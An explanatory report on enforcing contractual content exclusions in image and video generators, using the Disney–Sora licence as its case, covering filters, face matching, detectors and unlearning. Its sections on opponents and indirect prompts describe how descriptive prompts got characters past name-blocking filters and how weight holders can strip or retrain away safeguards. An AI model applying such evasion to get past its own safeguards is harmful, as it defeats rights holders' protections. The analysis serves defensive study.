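# Can contractual limits on what a generative model produces be enforced technically?

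## What an exclusion clause is and where it can be enforced

A generative model is a program that produces pictures, video, speech or text on request, after training on a very large number of examples. An exclusion clause is a contract term that names content such a model must not produce, such as an actor's face, a cartoon character, or an otherwise permitted character in a sexual scene. The clause protects the rights holder, the studio, artist or performer whose work or likeness it covers. It binds the provider, the company that runs or supplies the model. The user, who types the request (the prompt), has usually signed nothing with the rights holder and may not know the clause exists.

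On December 11, 2025, the Walt Disney Company and OpenAI announced a prominent licence of this kind, a three-year deal covering OpenAI's video generator, Sora. According to OpenAI (2025), users could put over 200 characters from the Disney, Pixar, Marvel and Star Wars catalogues into short videos and still images, along with costumes, props, vehicles and settings. The characters were all animated figures, masked figures or creatures, and the licence excluded all talent likenesses and voices. Users could therefore generate Han Solo only in an "animated or illustrated" version, without Harrison Ford's face. According to Axios' *Walt Disney to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, license characters for Sora* (2025), the deal also included a long "brand appendix" of uses Disney did not want its characters associated with, and a joint steering committee to monitor what users made.

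The exclusion of performers was worded in more than one way. Axios reported that users could not use any voices associated with the characters. In Disney's *Q1 FY26 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), Bob Iger, then the chief executive, spoke of about 250 characters that "do not include a human voice or face". Cinderella was on the announced list, so his description is accurate only if a drawn human face does not count. The announcement said the agreement "does not include" likenesses. Read literally, that withholds permission but does not promise that Sora will never draw Harrison Ford. The nearest thing to such a promise was a shared commitment to "robust controls" and to respecting people's rights over their own voice and likeness.

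This arrangement was never tested in practice. On March 24, 2026, OpenAI said it would discontinue Sora and that the two companies were winding down their partnership, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reported. The deal announced in December had been subject to the negotiation of definitive agreements, and a law firm's note, Hughes Hubbard's *Michael Traube Discusses Industry Implications After OpenAI's Sora Shutdown* (2026), states that the companies never finalised it. No money changed hands, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*.

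The characters probably never went live. OpenAI had expected them in early 2026, but 404 Media's *Disney's Sora Disaster Shows AI Will Not Revolutionize Hollywood* reported that Disney pulled out before anyone could build anything with them. The only source for this is one hostile article, and Disney's statement to Axios does not settle the question. The Sora app closed on April 26, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* set September 24 as the end date for the API, which other companies' software uses to call the model. The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* has since reported that the product may return. Disney now plans to build generative models tailored to its own properties with Adobe, according to Manfredi (2026), in *Disney, Adobe Launch Strategic Partnership to Advance AI-Powered Storytelling*.

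### Promises, house rules and laws

The Disney clause is an example of one kind of limit, a provider's promise to a rights holder. If a final contract had required OpenAI to keep actors' faces out of Sora's output, and Sora had produced one anyway, Disney would have had a claim against OpenAI. That contract would have given Disney no claim against the user who typed the prompt.

Providers also restrict their own customers. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* explains that OpenAI blocked depictions of public figures in Sora, except those who had joined the app's "characters" feature, which let people share their likeness and revoke access at any time. A provider can write or drop a rule like this without asking a rights holder, and can enforce it by refusing requests or closing accounts.

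A legal prohibition doesn't need a contract. Disney and NBCUniversal relied on copyright when they sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025. Legal and contractual limits can also apply to the same video. According to Axios' *Disney comes to Sora*, SAG-AFTRA, the American performers' union, said it would watch the Disney deal for compliance with the union's own contracts and with the laws protecting image, voice and likeness. But a parody of a licensed character may be lawful and still violate a brand appendix.

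### How an image model turns words into a picture

Whichever kind of limit applies, the provider has to make it work on the same machinery. Most current image and video generators are diffusion models, which Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI*, call the dominant design. Training starts from a captioned picture and adds random noise to it in many small steps:

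x_t = √(1 − β_t) · x_(t−1) + √β_t · ε

Here x_t is the picture after t steps, ε is fresh random noise, and β_t is a small number that sets how much noise step t adds. After enough steps, only static is left. A neural network receives the noisy picture, the step number and the caption, and estimates the noise. Training slightly adjusts the network's weights, or parameters, after each error. A large model has billions of these weights, and they stay fixed once training ends.

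To generate a picture, the program works in reverse. A text encoder, usually a separate network, first converts the prompt into an embedding, which is a list of vectors, roughly one for each word or piece of a word. Phrases with similar meanings get similar numbers. The program then starts from pure noise, has the denoising network estimate the noise, subtracts part of that estimate and repeats, often a few dozen times, until a picture emerges. Many models, including Stable Diffusion, do this on a compressed version of the picture and expand it at the end.

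The prompt influences the picture through cross-attention. At every generation step, each region of the unfinished picture produces a query vector, and each piece of the prompt supplies a key vector and a value vector. The better a region's query matches a piece's key, the more that piece's value contributes to the region. For "Han Solo on a beach", some regions draw mostly on the name and others mostly on "beach". Some methods of concept erasure, which make a trained image model stop depicting a chosen person or thing, work by editing cross-attention.

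One more mechanism sets how closely the picture follows the prompt. At each step the network estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without it, and the program exaggerates the difference:

ε_used = ε_without + s · (ε_with − ε_without)

In classifier-free guidance, a larger guidance scale, s, makes the picture match the prompt more closely. Engineers can also reverse the guidance to steer the picture away from unwanted content during generation.

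A model's ability to draw Han Solo is spread over weights that it also uses to draw other men, waistcoats and spaceships, so there is no separate entry for him to delete. An indirect prompt, which describes the content without naming it, can produce an embedding that leads to much the same face as his name does.

Video models mostly apply the same denoising to many frames together, so that a face stays the same from one frame to the next. Voice models turn text into speech and often accept a short recording of a speaker to imitate, so a user can supply a voice that was not in the training data. Text models write one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, choosing each based on those before it. Some image generators also work token by token, and Shi and colleagues warn that research on protecting content has mostly not covered them. It is unclear whether they share the weaknesses of diffusion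 models.

### Where a limit can act

A provider can intervene at five points between collecting training data and delivering a result. How effective an intervention is depends heavily on whether the model is hosted or open-weight. Users can reach a hosted model only through the provider's service, while anyone with a copy of an open-weight model's parameters can run and change it without the provider seeing.

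| Point | What the provider can do | What remains once someone else holds the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Leave out examples of the excluded content | The gap, until the holder trains the model further |
| Weights | Alter a trained model so that the content stops appearing | The alteration, until the holder trains the model further |
| Prompt | Block or rewrite a request (a prompt filter) | Nothing, if the holder leaves the filter out |
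| Output | Inspect the result with a second model and withhold it (an output classifier) | Nothing, if the holder leaves the classifier out |
| User account | Restrict uploads, keep records, suspend offenders | Nothing, since there is no account |

Keeping data out of training is removal, because the data never influences the parameters. Filters are a form of suppression, since they block an output or make it less likely regardless of what the parameters still hold. Shi and colleagues make a related distinction between controlling what a model takes in and constraining what it expresses. They rate prompt-level checks as light and practical for commercial services but limited, partly because the underlying capability stays intact. Altering a trained model's weights may achieve either removal or suppression, and experiments are needed to determine which one a given method achieves.

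OpenAI's hosted products show the later points in use. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0, the document that sets out the model's risks and safeguards, describes classifiers that refuse some requests before they reach the image model. A separate monitor then checks all input text and images, and checks the finished picture before the user sees it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes the same foundations with added safeguards.

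The list is longer for video. OpenAI's Sora 2 checks prompts, output frames, audio transcripts, comments and scene descriptions. A transcript records the words spoken but not the sound of the voice, so checking it cannot by itself keep an actor's voice out. At the account level, OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* describes a launch by limited invitation and restrictions on uploading images of photorealistic people or any video.

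Some exclusions make sense only at certain enforcement points. Under Sora's revocable consent, the same face was permitted for one user and barred for another, and permission could be withdrawn suddenly. Users of a hosted model normally share one set of weights, so the filters and account system have to enforce a rule like this. Removing material from the training data suits content that no user may ever have, but a brand appendix can forbid a combination of things that are harmless separately. If Disney licenses Mickey Mouse but does not want him holding a gun, removing either Mickey or guns from the training data would damage a good deal of permitted output.

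Sora went from permissive to strict. When Sora 2 launched, users could freely generate characters such as Pikachu and SpongeBob SquarePants. TheWrap's *RIP Sora* recounts that studios objected to having to opt out, and that OpenAI then promised safeguards. The model could evidently already draw those characters, so any filter added afterwards suppressed an existing ability.

### What an opponent can reach

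Most people who obtain excluded content from a model do not need to make a serious effort to get around its limits. They type an ordinary prompt, perhaps a vague or indirect one, and the model produces a familiar face. If a limit does not prevent this, it fails in normal use.

A determined user of a hosted model is harder to stop. This person sends many adversarial prompts, which are requests designed or optimised to obtain the excluded content, and learns from each refusal. The provider still has some advantages, because the user sees only results and refusals, and each attempt takes time and often money. Every attempt also passes through the provider's systems, so the provider can suspend an account that shows a pattern of attempts.

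The provider loses those advantages once someone else has the weights. Prompt filters and output classifiers are separate programs, so the holder can run the model without them. The holder can also train the model further on pictures of the excluded character, which restores what the provider left out or removed. Even perfect removal from the training data only delays the holder, and how long depends on how much data and computing power the retraining needs.

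A hosted model can leak, which blurs the line between the last two situations. Shi and colleagues cite NovelAI, which built image models on Stable Diffusion and reported a breach involving its proprietary software and source code. They observe that once such material circulates, its owner may lose practical control over what others do with it. They also describe distillation, in which someone uses a hosted model's outputs to train a substitute. One countermeasure is model locking, which makes a stolen copy work badly without a secret key, but they describe the field as still small. A provider that uses filters to keep its promise to a rights holder therefore also relies on keeping its weights secret.

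### What "enforced" can mean

Under the strictest definition, an exclusion clause is enforced only if the model never produces the excluded output. No test can establish this for a general-purpose image model. Generation starts from random noise, so a single prompt can yield a vast number of different pictures, and the number of possible prompts is practically unlimited. Removing the excluded content from the training data comes closest to meeting this definition, provided the content is narrow and the provider can find every example of it. Even then, a user may upload a reference picture that supplies what was removed, such as a person's face.

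A provider can test the claim that an excluded output occurs rarely. But the claim needs a rate, and the rate means little without the number of requests it applies to. Suppose that a service receives a million requests a day that come near an excluded likeness, and that its filters miss one in a thousand. The filters succeed 99.9 per cent of the time, and the service still produces a thousand unwanted videos a day. The rate also depends on the users, since determined users will get different results from ordinary ones. A provider can usually lower the miss rate by refusing more requests, but this causes more false blocks, which are permitted requests that the filter turns away, such as those for the illustrated Han Solo that Disney's licence allowed.

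Alternatively, the provider may catch the output and correct the problem, which is roughly what happened with Bryan Cranston. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* had listed misuse of likeness as a risk with the first Sora, but in 2025 users of Sora 2 were still able to generate the actor's voice and likeness without his consent. Axios reported that OpenAI then strengthened its guardrails, which the president of SAG-AFTRA welcomed. OpenAI also says it honours takedown requests from creators, though Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* notes that the company's account of its safeguards came without external evaluation data.

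The steering committee in the Disney deal was partly a remedy of this sort, since it was to look for violations among videos that users had already made. Remedies can come too late, because a video may have spread to other platforms before anyone acts. They also depend on someone noticing the violation. A provider can search the output of its own service, but it cannot see what someone generates with an open-weight model on their own computer, and the rights holder will learn of it only if the result appears in public.

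## Turning a clause into something a machine can check

Someone has to decide that a video is forbidden before a provider can block it or take it down. The phrase "talent likenesses" is too vague to settle this. Lawyers can argue about its meaning later, but an engineer needs a decision rule, a procedure that takes one output and returns "allowed", "excluded" or "ask a person". Without one, nobody knows which pictures to leave out of the training data or what a filter should stop. Two people who test the same model can also report very different failure rates because they counted different things.

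*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues that there is no obvious or appropriate way to turn an open-ended target such as "Spiderman" into a concrete task for an algorithm. An engineer can find and delete a particular picture of Spiderman, but the general idea of him is a pattern that the model has learned from many pictures. Any decision rule therefore only approximates what the parties meant. Unless the studio and the provider choose the rule themselves, that choice will fall to whoever builds the filter.

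### Five versions of Han Solo

As OpenAI announced it, the Disney licence allowed an illustrated Han Solo but not Harrison Ford's face or voice. Videomaker's *Landmark agreement means Disney characters are coming to OpenAI Sora* gives the natural reading for Wolverine, which is that a user who asked for him would get a generic comic-book version who neither looks nor sounds like Hugh Jackman. That reading settles the easy cases. The table applies the announced wording to five pictures a model might produce.

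| Output | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cartoon Han Solo with a generic face | Allowed | This is the illustrated version that Disney offered |
| Photorealistic stranger in Han Solo's costume | Disputed | No performer appears and the licence covers costumes, but it covers Han Solo himself only in animated or illustrated form |
| Photorealistic Harrison Ford, as he looked in 1977 | Excluded | This is the performer's likeness |
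| Photorealistic man who looks a lot like Ford | Disputed | The wording doesn't say how much resemblance makes a likeness |
| Photorealistic Ford at eighty | Excluded | It is still his likeness, though software that has only old photographs of him may miss it |

Even the first row has ambiguous cases, since a skilled caricature is both a drawing and a recognisable picture of Ford. "Animated" is also ambiguous, because computer animation can look almost like a photograph. A rule for this one character therefore needs at least two checks, one for the form of the picture and one for the face.

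### How face matching works

Face-recognition software first finds the face in each of two pictures and aligns it to a standard position. A neural network then turns each face into an embedding, as a text encoder does with words. ArcFace, which *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) used to compare generated faces, produces 512 numbers per face. Its training pulls pictures of the same person together and pushes pictures of different people apart. The software then calculates a similarity score, often the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings:

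s = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here, a could be the embedding of a generated face and b the embedding of a reference photograph of Ford. The closer s is to 1, the more alike the faces are. The software reports a match if s is at least a threshold T.

The system's owner sets the threshold T to carry out a policy, according to Grother (2026) in *Face Recognition*, a talk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The scores also have no common scale. Grother, Ngan and Watson stress in *State of the Art in Biometrics* that scores are not probabilities or percentage matches, and that different products use different ranges. A contract that forbade "any similarity above 0.8" would mean little unless it also named the software.

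If the provider lowers T, the software catches more pictures of Ford but also blocks more pictures of strangers (false matches). Raising T reduces false matches but lets more pictures of Ford through (missed matches). Engineers usually decide what rate of false matches they can tolerate, find the value of T that gives that rate on real photographs, and accept the missed matches that result.

The tolerable rate of false matches varies greatly with the purpose. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* reports face-recognition test results with each product's threshold set to give 3 false matches in 100,000 comparisons overall. *FaceKit* (2026), which presents a toolkit for research on rare diseases, used a much looser threshold to test whether its image generator gave away the identities of patients in its training data. At that threshold, 1 per cent of real photographs of other patients matched someone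 in the training set. With the face-recognition model ArcFace, 0.17 per cent of 4,746 generated faces did.

A provider could use this method for an exclusion clause, but a 1 per cent false match rate would be far too high for a long list of performers. Suppose a service compares every generated face with 1,000 protected actors. At 1 per cent per comparison, nearly all faces that depict none of those actors would still match somebody on the list. A rate of 3 in 100,000 would reduce that to about 3 per cent.

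Error rates also differ between groups of people. Grother shows results for one product whose threshold was meant to give about 1 false match in 33,000. Among men aged 20 to 35, the actual rate ranged from about 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,550, depending on their region of birth. A studio that required the same threshold for all its actors would cause many more false blocks for some of them than for others.

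Better pictures don't solve the problem of look-alikes. According to NIST, false matches come mainly from faces that really are similar, and they occur even in pristine photographs. Grother and colleagues added Mei Ngan's picture to a collection of 12 million police photographs and had ten algorithms search it for her sister's face. All ten returned Ngan as the closest match, with a weak score. Whether a weak score counts as a match depends on the threshold, so the software can measure how much a stranger resembles Ford but can't determine whether the resemblance amounts to his likeness.

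Ageing causes the opposite error, since the same person scores lower as the years pass. Newer software is much better at handling this. Grother compares two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, while two recent ones matched them strongly. But he still lists long-term ageing among the remaining sources of error, along with very poor image quality. A reference set for Ford should therefore cover his whole career.

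Video adds small, blurred and half-turned faces. Grother reports that turning the head sideways increases both kinds of error, and that a face only 32 by 24 pixels can score highly against the wrong person. A model that has learned Han Solo from film stills will also tend to draw men who look somewhat like Ford. Their faces will score near the threshold, where the software is least reliable, so error rates published from tests on ordinary photographs are probably too optimistic for this job.

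### Voices and characters

Voice matching works the same way as face matching. A network turns a recording into an embedding, and the software compares it with those of reference recordings and applies a threshold. Impressionists pose the same problem here that look-alikes do for faces. The voice needs its own check because a permitted cartoon of Han Solo becomes an excluded output if it speaks in Ford's voice.

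Characters are harder to measure, since Mickey Mouse can be fat or thin, drawn or knitted. Researchers usually give the picture to a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images. In *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, He, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI's GPT-4V whether it could detect any copyrighted character. On 200 generated pictures that six of the researchers had also labelled, its answer matched the majority label 82.5 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.65. Kappa between the human labellers was mostly only about 0.6 to 0.8, so some of the disagreement comes from the question itself. GPT-4V's accuracy fell to 69 per cent when the researchers asked about a particular character by name.

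A larger test produced worse results. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, 2026), a report from Sony AI, tested 14 openly available vision-language models on 14,809 pictures, some of which contained characters, celebrities or logos. The best model was right 67.7 per cent of the time. Since 54 per cent of the pictures contained no protected content, a program that always answered "no" would have scored 54 per cent. The researchers also found that models from the same family as the winner tended to report protected content where there was none. They cite a similar result from earlier work by Xu and colleagues, in which the models found more than 80 per cent of the protected content, but fewer than 60 per cent of their detections were correct.

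False alarms matter more as violations become rarer. Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs show an excluded character. A detector that catches 80 of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 9,900 will raise 575 alarms, 495 of them false. Counting every alarm as a violation would put the number of violations at nearly six times the true figure.

A detector like the one He and colleagues used would also be wrong for the Disney licence. It looks for any copyrighted character, so it ought to flag the cartoon Han Solo that users were allowed to make. A vision-language model can compare faces instead, and *Unlearn in Context* (2026) used one to grade whether a given celebrity appeared in a generated picture. A "good" score meant that someone in the picture appeared to be that person, even with a partly distorted face, and "excellent" meant that the person was clearly there. The provider would still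 face the threshold problem, because it would have to decide which of these verbal grades counts as a violation.

### Requests that never name the character

A list of banned names would be much simpler than any of these detectors, but it would not be enough. The first systematic study of indirect prompts for copyrighted characters, by He and colleagues, tested five image models and one video model on 50 well-known characters from 18 studios and subsidiaries, including Mario, Batman, Elsa and Yoda. Most of the analysis used Playground v2.5, an open-weight image model. About 60 per cent of the characters appeared when the prompt was just the character's name, and about 48 per cent still appeared when it was a description of about 60 words that left out the name.

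Much shorter prompts also worked, and "videogame, plumber" consistently produced Mario. The researchers also tried prompts made of words that often occur near a character's name in LAION, a huge public collection of captioned web images. Five such words did almost as well as the full description, and twenty did better. This suggests that the model had learned to link quite general words with one famous character because they appeared together so often in its training captions.

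Descriptions worked best when their embeddings were closest to the embedding of the character's name. Given the closest of 100 descriptions for each character, the model drew about half of the 50 characters. Given the most distant, it drew 16, and given the name with one random letter changed, it drew only 8. A good description can therefore work better than a misspelled name, though a filter that looks for names is probably more likely to catch the misspelling.

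These prompts require very little access, since anyone can type a description of a character. Some descriptions also got past OpenAI's DALL·E 3, which blocked the characters' names. Only ranking the descriptions and keywords required more, either the model's text encoder or a large collection of captions. Some users will also get a protected character without wanting one, which could happen to anyone who asks for a plumber in a video game.

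Hoag and colleagues extended the work to 201 subjects, including celebrities and company logos, and to 14 image models, tested in March 2026. Averaged over the models, prompts that named the subject produced recognisable protected content about 50 per cent of the time, and indirect prompts did so 27 to 28 per cent of the time. The figure for indirect prompts is not directly comparable with the 48 per cent in the earlier study, because the later study included less famous subjects, used a different detector, and counted refused requests as prompts that produced nothing.

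The most useful result for an actor's face is that celebrities appeared less often than any other category. In a small set of sample pictures, the detector found Daniel Craig in 19 of 56 attempts and Wonder Woman in 40. Hoag and colleagues suggest that the descriptions of celebrities were too generic, or that providers had removed celebrities from training data or altered their faces. The first explanation is easy to believe, because many men have short dark hair, blue eyes and a strong jaw. But the automatically written descriptions varied in quality (one gave Wonder Woman golden hair), so a patient user could probably write better ones.

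Han Solo combines the two categories. A costume, a blaster and a spaceship identify the character quite precisely, and if the model learned him from film stills, it may also generate Ford's face. The Disney clause depended on how often a request for a character also produces the actor's face, and none of these experiments measured that.

### Why copyright law has no formula to lend

Courts in many countries test for copyright infringement by asking whether a work is substantially similar to a protected one. He and colleagues explain that courts weigh several factors case by case, so no universal number can define infringement. The researchers therefore asked a narrower question, whether people would recognise the generated figure as an existing character. A "yes" makes infringement more likely but does not prove it. Hoag and colleagues likewise say that their detector's verdict is not a legal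 conclusion.

A similarity score cannot replace a court's judgment, as Mickey Mouse shows. The law treats a character as a combination of distinctive features. When He and colleagues wrote in 2024, the original Mickey of *Steamboat Willie*, who wore no gloves, was in the public domain, while the familiar gloved version was still protected. An image-comparison program would rate the two as very similar, but the legal answer could depend on the gloves, and it changes as copyrights expire.

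Copyright protects the character but not Ford's face. In the United States, the right of publicity covers the commercial use of a person's likeness. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2026) describes likeness and artistic style as difficult to define exactly, and notes that imitating a style has not usually counted as copyright infringement. The parties to a contract can still agree that a likeness is whatever a named detector or panel recognises as Ford, even if a judge applying publicity law might disagree.

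### Forbidden scenes

Exclusions of context forbid a permitted character in certain situations, and they are harder to check than exclusions of identity. Suppose Disney's brand appendix had said that no character may appear drunk. The detector would have to find Han Solo, detect drunkenness, and attribute it to him rather than to the alien beside him. If the first two steps each succeed 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the detector catches at most 64 per cent of violations. It must also avoid flagging a sober Han Solo in the cantina where film audiences first met him.

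The number of cases also grows quickly. With 200 characters, a provider needs 200 identity checks. Adding 50 forbidden situations creates 10,000 combinations, and most have no example until a user makes one.

Some of the relevant context cannot be seen in the output. The same clip of Han Solo may be a birthday greeting or an unauthorised advertisement, depending on what its maker does with it. Bogen and colleagues argue that no technical method can control such later uses, because it would have to anticipate how people might behave in a potentially infinite number of settings.

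Hutiri and colleagues propose checking the rights holder's conditions when the user makes a request, using software agents to compare the user's intended use with the uses the rights holder has approved. The provider would then have information about the intended use that isn't in the finished picture, and could allow a charity video while refusing an advertisement. But the check depends on users describing their purpose honestly, and those who mean to break the rule have a reason to lie.

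### What a usable specification contains

A specification for the Han Solo clause could be quite short. The entries below are one possible version.

| Part | Entry for Han Solo |
|---|---|
| Excluded set | Harrison Ford's face and voice at any age, including drawn caricatures, with reference photographs and recordings from his whole career |
| Near neighbours that must stay available | Illustrated Han Solo with a generic face, other space pilots, and men of Ford's age and build who are not Ford |
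| Detector | A named face matcher, voice matcher and vision-language model, each with its version, and a rule for sampling video frames |
| Threshold | The highest acceptable rate of false matches on an agreed set of real and generated faces |
| Human ruling | A named panel, a deadline, and a record of past decisions |

Providers are most likely to neglect the near neighbours, because a model that refuses everything produces no violations. He et al. guarded against this with a second score. They asked another vision-language model whether each picture showed the general thing the user wanted, such as a cartoon mouse for Mickey, and recorded the probability of a "yes". A defence such as prompt rewriting had to reduce the number of detected characters without lowering this score. For Han Solo, the equivalent would be a fixed set of permitted requests that the service must continue to fulfil.

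The threshold can be a pair of numbers. Grother distinguishes systems that decide by themselves from those that return candidates for a person to review. A provider could combine the two by blocking videos with high scores, passing those with low scores and sending the rest to the panel. The width of the middle band would then depend on how many reviewers the provider has. If a service makes a million videos a day and 1 per cent fall into the band, the panel has to make 10,000 rulings a day. It could probably review only appeals and a random sample.

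People are not a perfect standard either. Grother and colleagues describe research in which accuracy at comparing faces varied widely even among trained examiners, although some scored perfectly. It would make sense to test panel members before appointing them. It also matters whether they already know the face. *NAMESAKES* (2026), a study of the people image models have memorised, asked raters whether they recognised each celebrity before they scored the resemblance from 1 to 5. A panel ruling on Ford could do the same, and the contract could set the average score at which a look-alike counts as a likeness.

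## Leaving content out of training, and unlearning it afterwards

A provider can first apply a specification like the one for Han Solo when it chooses the training data. If it leaves out every picture of Harrison Ford, it seems that the model can't produce his face. A provider that has already trained its model has to turn to unlearning, a family of methods meant to undo what a trained model learned.

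Bogen and colleagues point out that "unlearning" now refers both to removing the influence of given data from a model's parameters and to merely suppressing outputs. Researchers first worked on removal, because European law gives people a right to have companies erase their personal data. With generative models, people came to care more about what a model produces, and most unlearning methods for these models only suppress outputs. Bogen and colleagues think such methods have little to do with unlearning and more closely resemble the training companies use to make a model behave well.

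### Where removal and suppression part ways

In a paper presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, Bogen and colleagues describe five mismatches between the aims of unlearning and what its methods can do. One is that suppression is not a substitute for removal. If a contract forbade training on Ford's film stills, a provider that trained on them and then blocked every picture of him would still be in breach. Some rules require only suppression, though. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice decided that Google had to hide certain search results about a person from users in Europe, but did not necessarily have to delete the data behind them.

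Removing data does not guarantee that a model won't produce something like it. A text model can produce a phone number it never saw because it has learned what phone numbers look like. The provider also has to decide how much to remove. If it deletes every copyrighted image of Spiderman, photographs of people in Spiderman costumes at Halloween will remain. It might succeed by also removing everything to do with comic books, spiders, red and blue, and the human figure, but that would make the model much less useful.

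Changing a model does not fully control its outputs, which also depend on what the user types. Suppose a provider deletes one patient's records and retrains the model. A user who enters that patient's age and address may still get a correct guess about the patient's illness, because the model has learned from similar patients. In a related case, which Shumailov and colleagues call "ununlearning", the prompt itself supplies the missing knowledge. An uploaded photograph can do the same for an actor's face.

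People can put innocent-looking outputs to harmful use. Someone who has found a recipe for a toxic chemical elsewhere may only need the model to explain one step. Unlearning can also affect content the provider wanted to keep. To stop a model from drawing anything too close to Mickey Mouse, a provider might have to make it unlearn other cartoon mice, and deleting a set of facts can change a model's answers about apparently unrelated ones.

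A provider that removes content from training may still need it for an output filter. The filter can only block Spiderman if it can recognise him, so it probably has to learn from pictures of him. The specification for Han Solo called for reference photographs from Ford's whole career. A clause requiring the provider to delete every picture of Ford would disable the face matcher that protects him. A careful contract would let the provider keep those pictures for detection but forbid training the generator on them.

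### The Mickey Mouse in CommonCanvas

The clearest example of removal falling short is CommonCanvas, a text-to-image model. All the pictures in its training set carry Creative Commons licences, which allow others to reuse them, and none are unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse. Bogen and colleagues treat it as a "gold standard" model because it is roughly what a provider would get by deleting all such images and training from scratch.

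When a user types "Mickey Mouse", CommonCanvas can still produce a picture that a court might find substantially similar to the original character. Bogen and colleagues print one such picture beside a photograph from the training set. People had taken personal photographs that included Mickey at places such as Disney World and shared them under open licences. The photographers could license their own pictures, but that did not give anyone Disney's permission to copy the character. A model can learn Mickey's round ears and gloves from these photographs just as it can from film stills.

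The photographs could also matter in court, because a rights holder who alleges copying can use evidence that the other side had access to the work. Bogen and colleagues note that the photographs gave the training process access to Mickey's appearance. A provider would therefore have trouble arguing that the likeness arose independently.

This example doesn't show that removal is useless. CommonCanvas was trained on pictures selected by licence, not by what they showed, so Mickey stayed in the data. The model would satisfy a clause that said "no unlicensed Disney images in training" but breach one that said "the model must not draw Mickey Mouse", so a studio that wants the second promise should not accept the first as a substitute.

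The example is enough to refute a guarantee, but one picture doesn't show how often the name produces a recognisable Mickey, or how many photographs the model needed to learn him. Bogen and colleagues allow that removal could make similar outputs less likely. Measuring that effect would require training models with and without the official images and comparing how often they generate him. A single pair would not be enough, because training involves chance and two models trained on identical data can give noticeably different outputs.

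A provider could try to remove every depiction, including holiday photographs, by running a detector over the training set. A false match does less harm here than on a user's finished video. At 3 false matches per 100,000 comparisons, the rate NIST uses in its tests, a search for Ford among a billion faces would wrongly discard about 30,000 pictures, a negligible loss. The provider could therefore set a much looser threshold to catch more of the blurred and half-turned faces. A long list of performers leaves less room to do this. Even at the strict rate, a search for 1,000 performers would wrongly discard about 30 million pictures, and many of the strangers in them would look like somebody on the list.

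Even if a search removes every image of a character from the training data, a user can still describe the character, for example as a black-and-white cartoon mouse with round ears, red shorts and gloves. The text encoder may also have learned from its own training data to associate the character's name with those words. That could be enough to reproduce a simple cartoon. A particular man's face is much harder to describe in words, so removal probably works better for actors than for characters, though CommonCanvas offers no evidence about faces.

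### What it costs to take something out

The only certain way to remove something from an ordinary trained model is to train a new one without it. Retraining discards all the earlier computing work and is often prohibitively expensive for the largest models. Removal requests also keep arriving. A provider can batch them into one retraining run, but a performer who withdraws consent just after a run then has to wait for the next.

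Structural removal, also known as exact unlearning, reduces the work of retraining by planning for it in advance. In a well-known scheme by Bourtoule and colleagues, the provider divides the training data into separate parts, or shards, trains a model on each and combines their answers. To delete an example, the provider retrains only the model whose shard contained it. With 20 shards of equal size, this takes at most about a twentieth of the work of full retraining and gives an equally strong guarantee.

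Sharding works better for deleting one person's record than for removing a studio's character. If 100 pictures of Mickey are spread at random over 20 shards, the chance that a given shard has none is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 per cent, so the provider would usually have to retrain all 20 models. It could avoid this by putting all Disney material into one shard from the start, if it could find all of that material. Bogen and colleagues add two larger obstacles. A provider cannot apply structural removal to a model that it trained in the ordinary way, and the methods are very expensive at the scale of current generative models.

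Approximate removal changes the existing weights and aims for a model close to the one that retraining would have produced. A common definition of "close" requires that, for every set T of possible models,

P(unlearned model is in T) ≤ e^ε · P(retrained model is in T) + δ

and that the same holds with the two models exchanged. If ε and δ are both zero, nobody can tell the results of the two procedures apart. Larger values allow more of a trace to remain. This is a statement about probabilities, and the proofs depend on mathematical assumptions that a practical model may not meet. Bogen and colleagues also note that researchers developed nearly all these methods for models that sort things into categories, and that the methods don't carry over directly to models that write or draw.

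*Forget Me Not?*, a 2026 law review article by Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, recommends exact or certified unlearning for takedown requests with legal weight, because it leaves a record that an auditor can check, and lighter methods such as filters for daily use. The article also warns that someone who has the model from before and after unlearning can compare the two and may learn something about the deleted data. That comparison is easy with an open-weight model, since nobody can recall the old copies, which also still contain whatever the provider has since deleted.

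### Leaving out a whole subject

The strongest evidence in favour of filtering comes from text models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on ordinary web text and others on the same text without documents related to biological weapons. They then tested the models on harmless biology questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. They wanted to know whether the effect of filtering would last once other people had the weights.

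Their filter had two stages. The first searched for words on a blocklist, which another language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92 per cent of the training documents contained fewer than two of these words and passed without further checks. A small classifier could then be used to select which of the rest to discard. The classifier used less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training, and the whole filtering process took about a day and a half on 80 high-end chips. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded everything the blocklist had caught, about 8 per cent of the main training documents. They preferred to discard too much rather than too little, and found no loss of the model's ability in unrelated subjects.

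Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46 per cent on the original multiple-choice questions, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, and added a format in which the model never sees the options side by side. In that format, the filtered models did about as well as chance.

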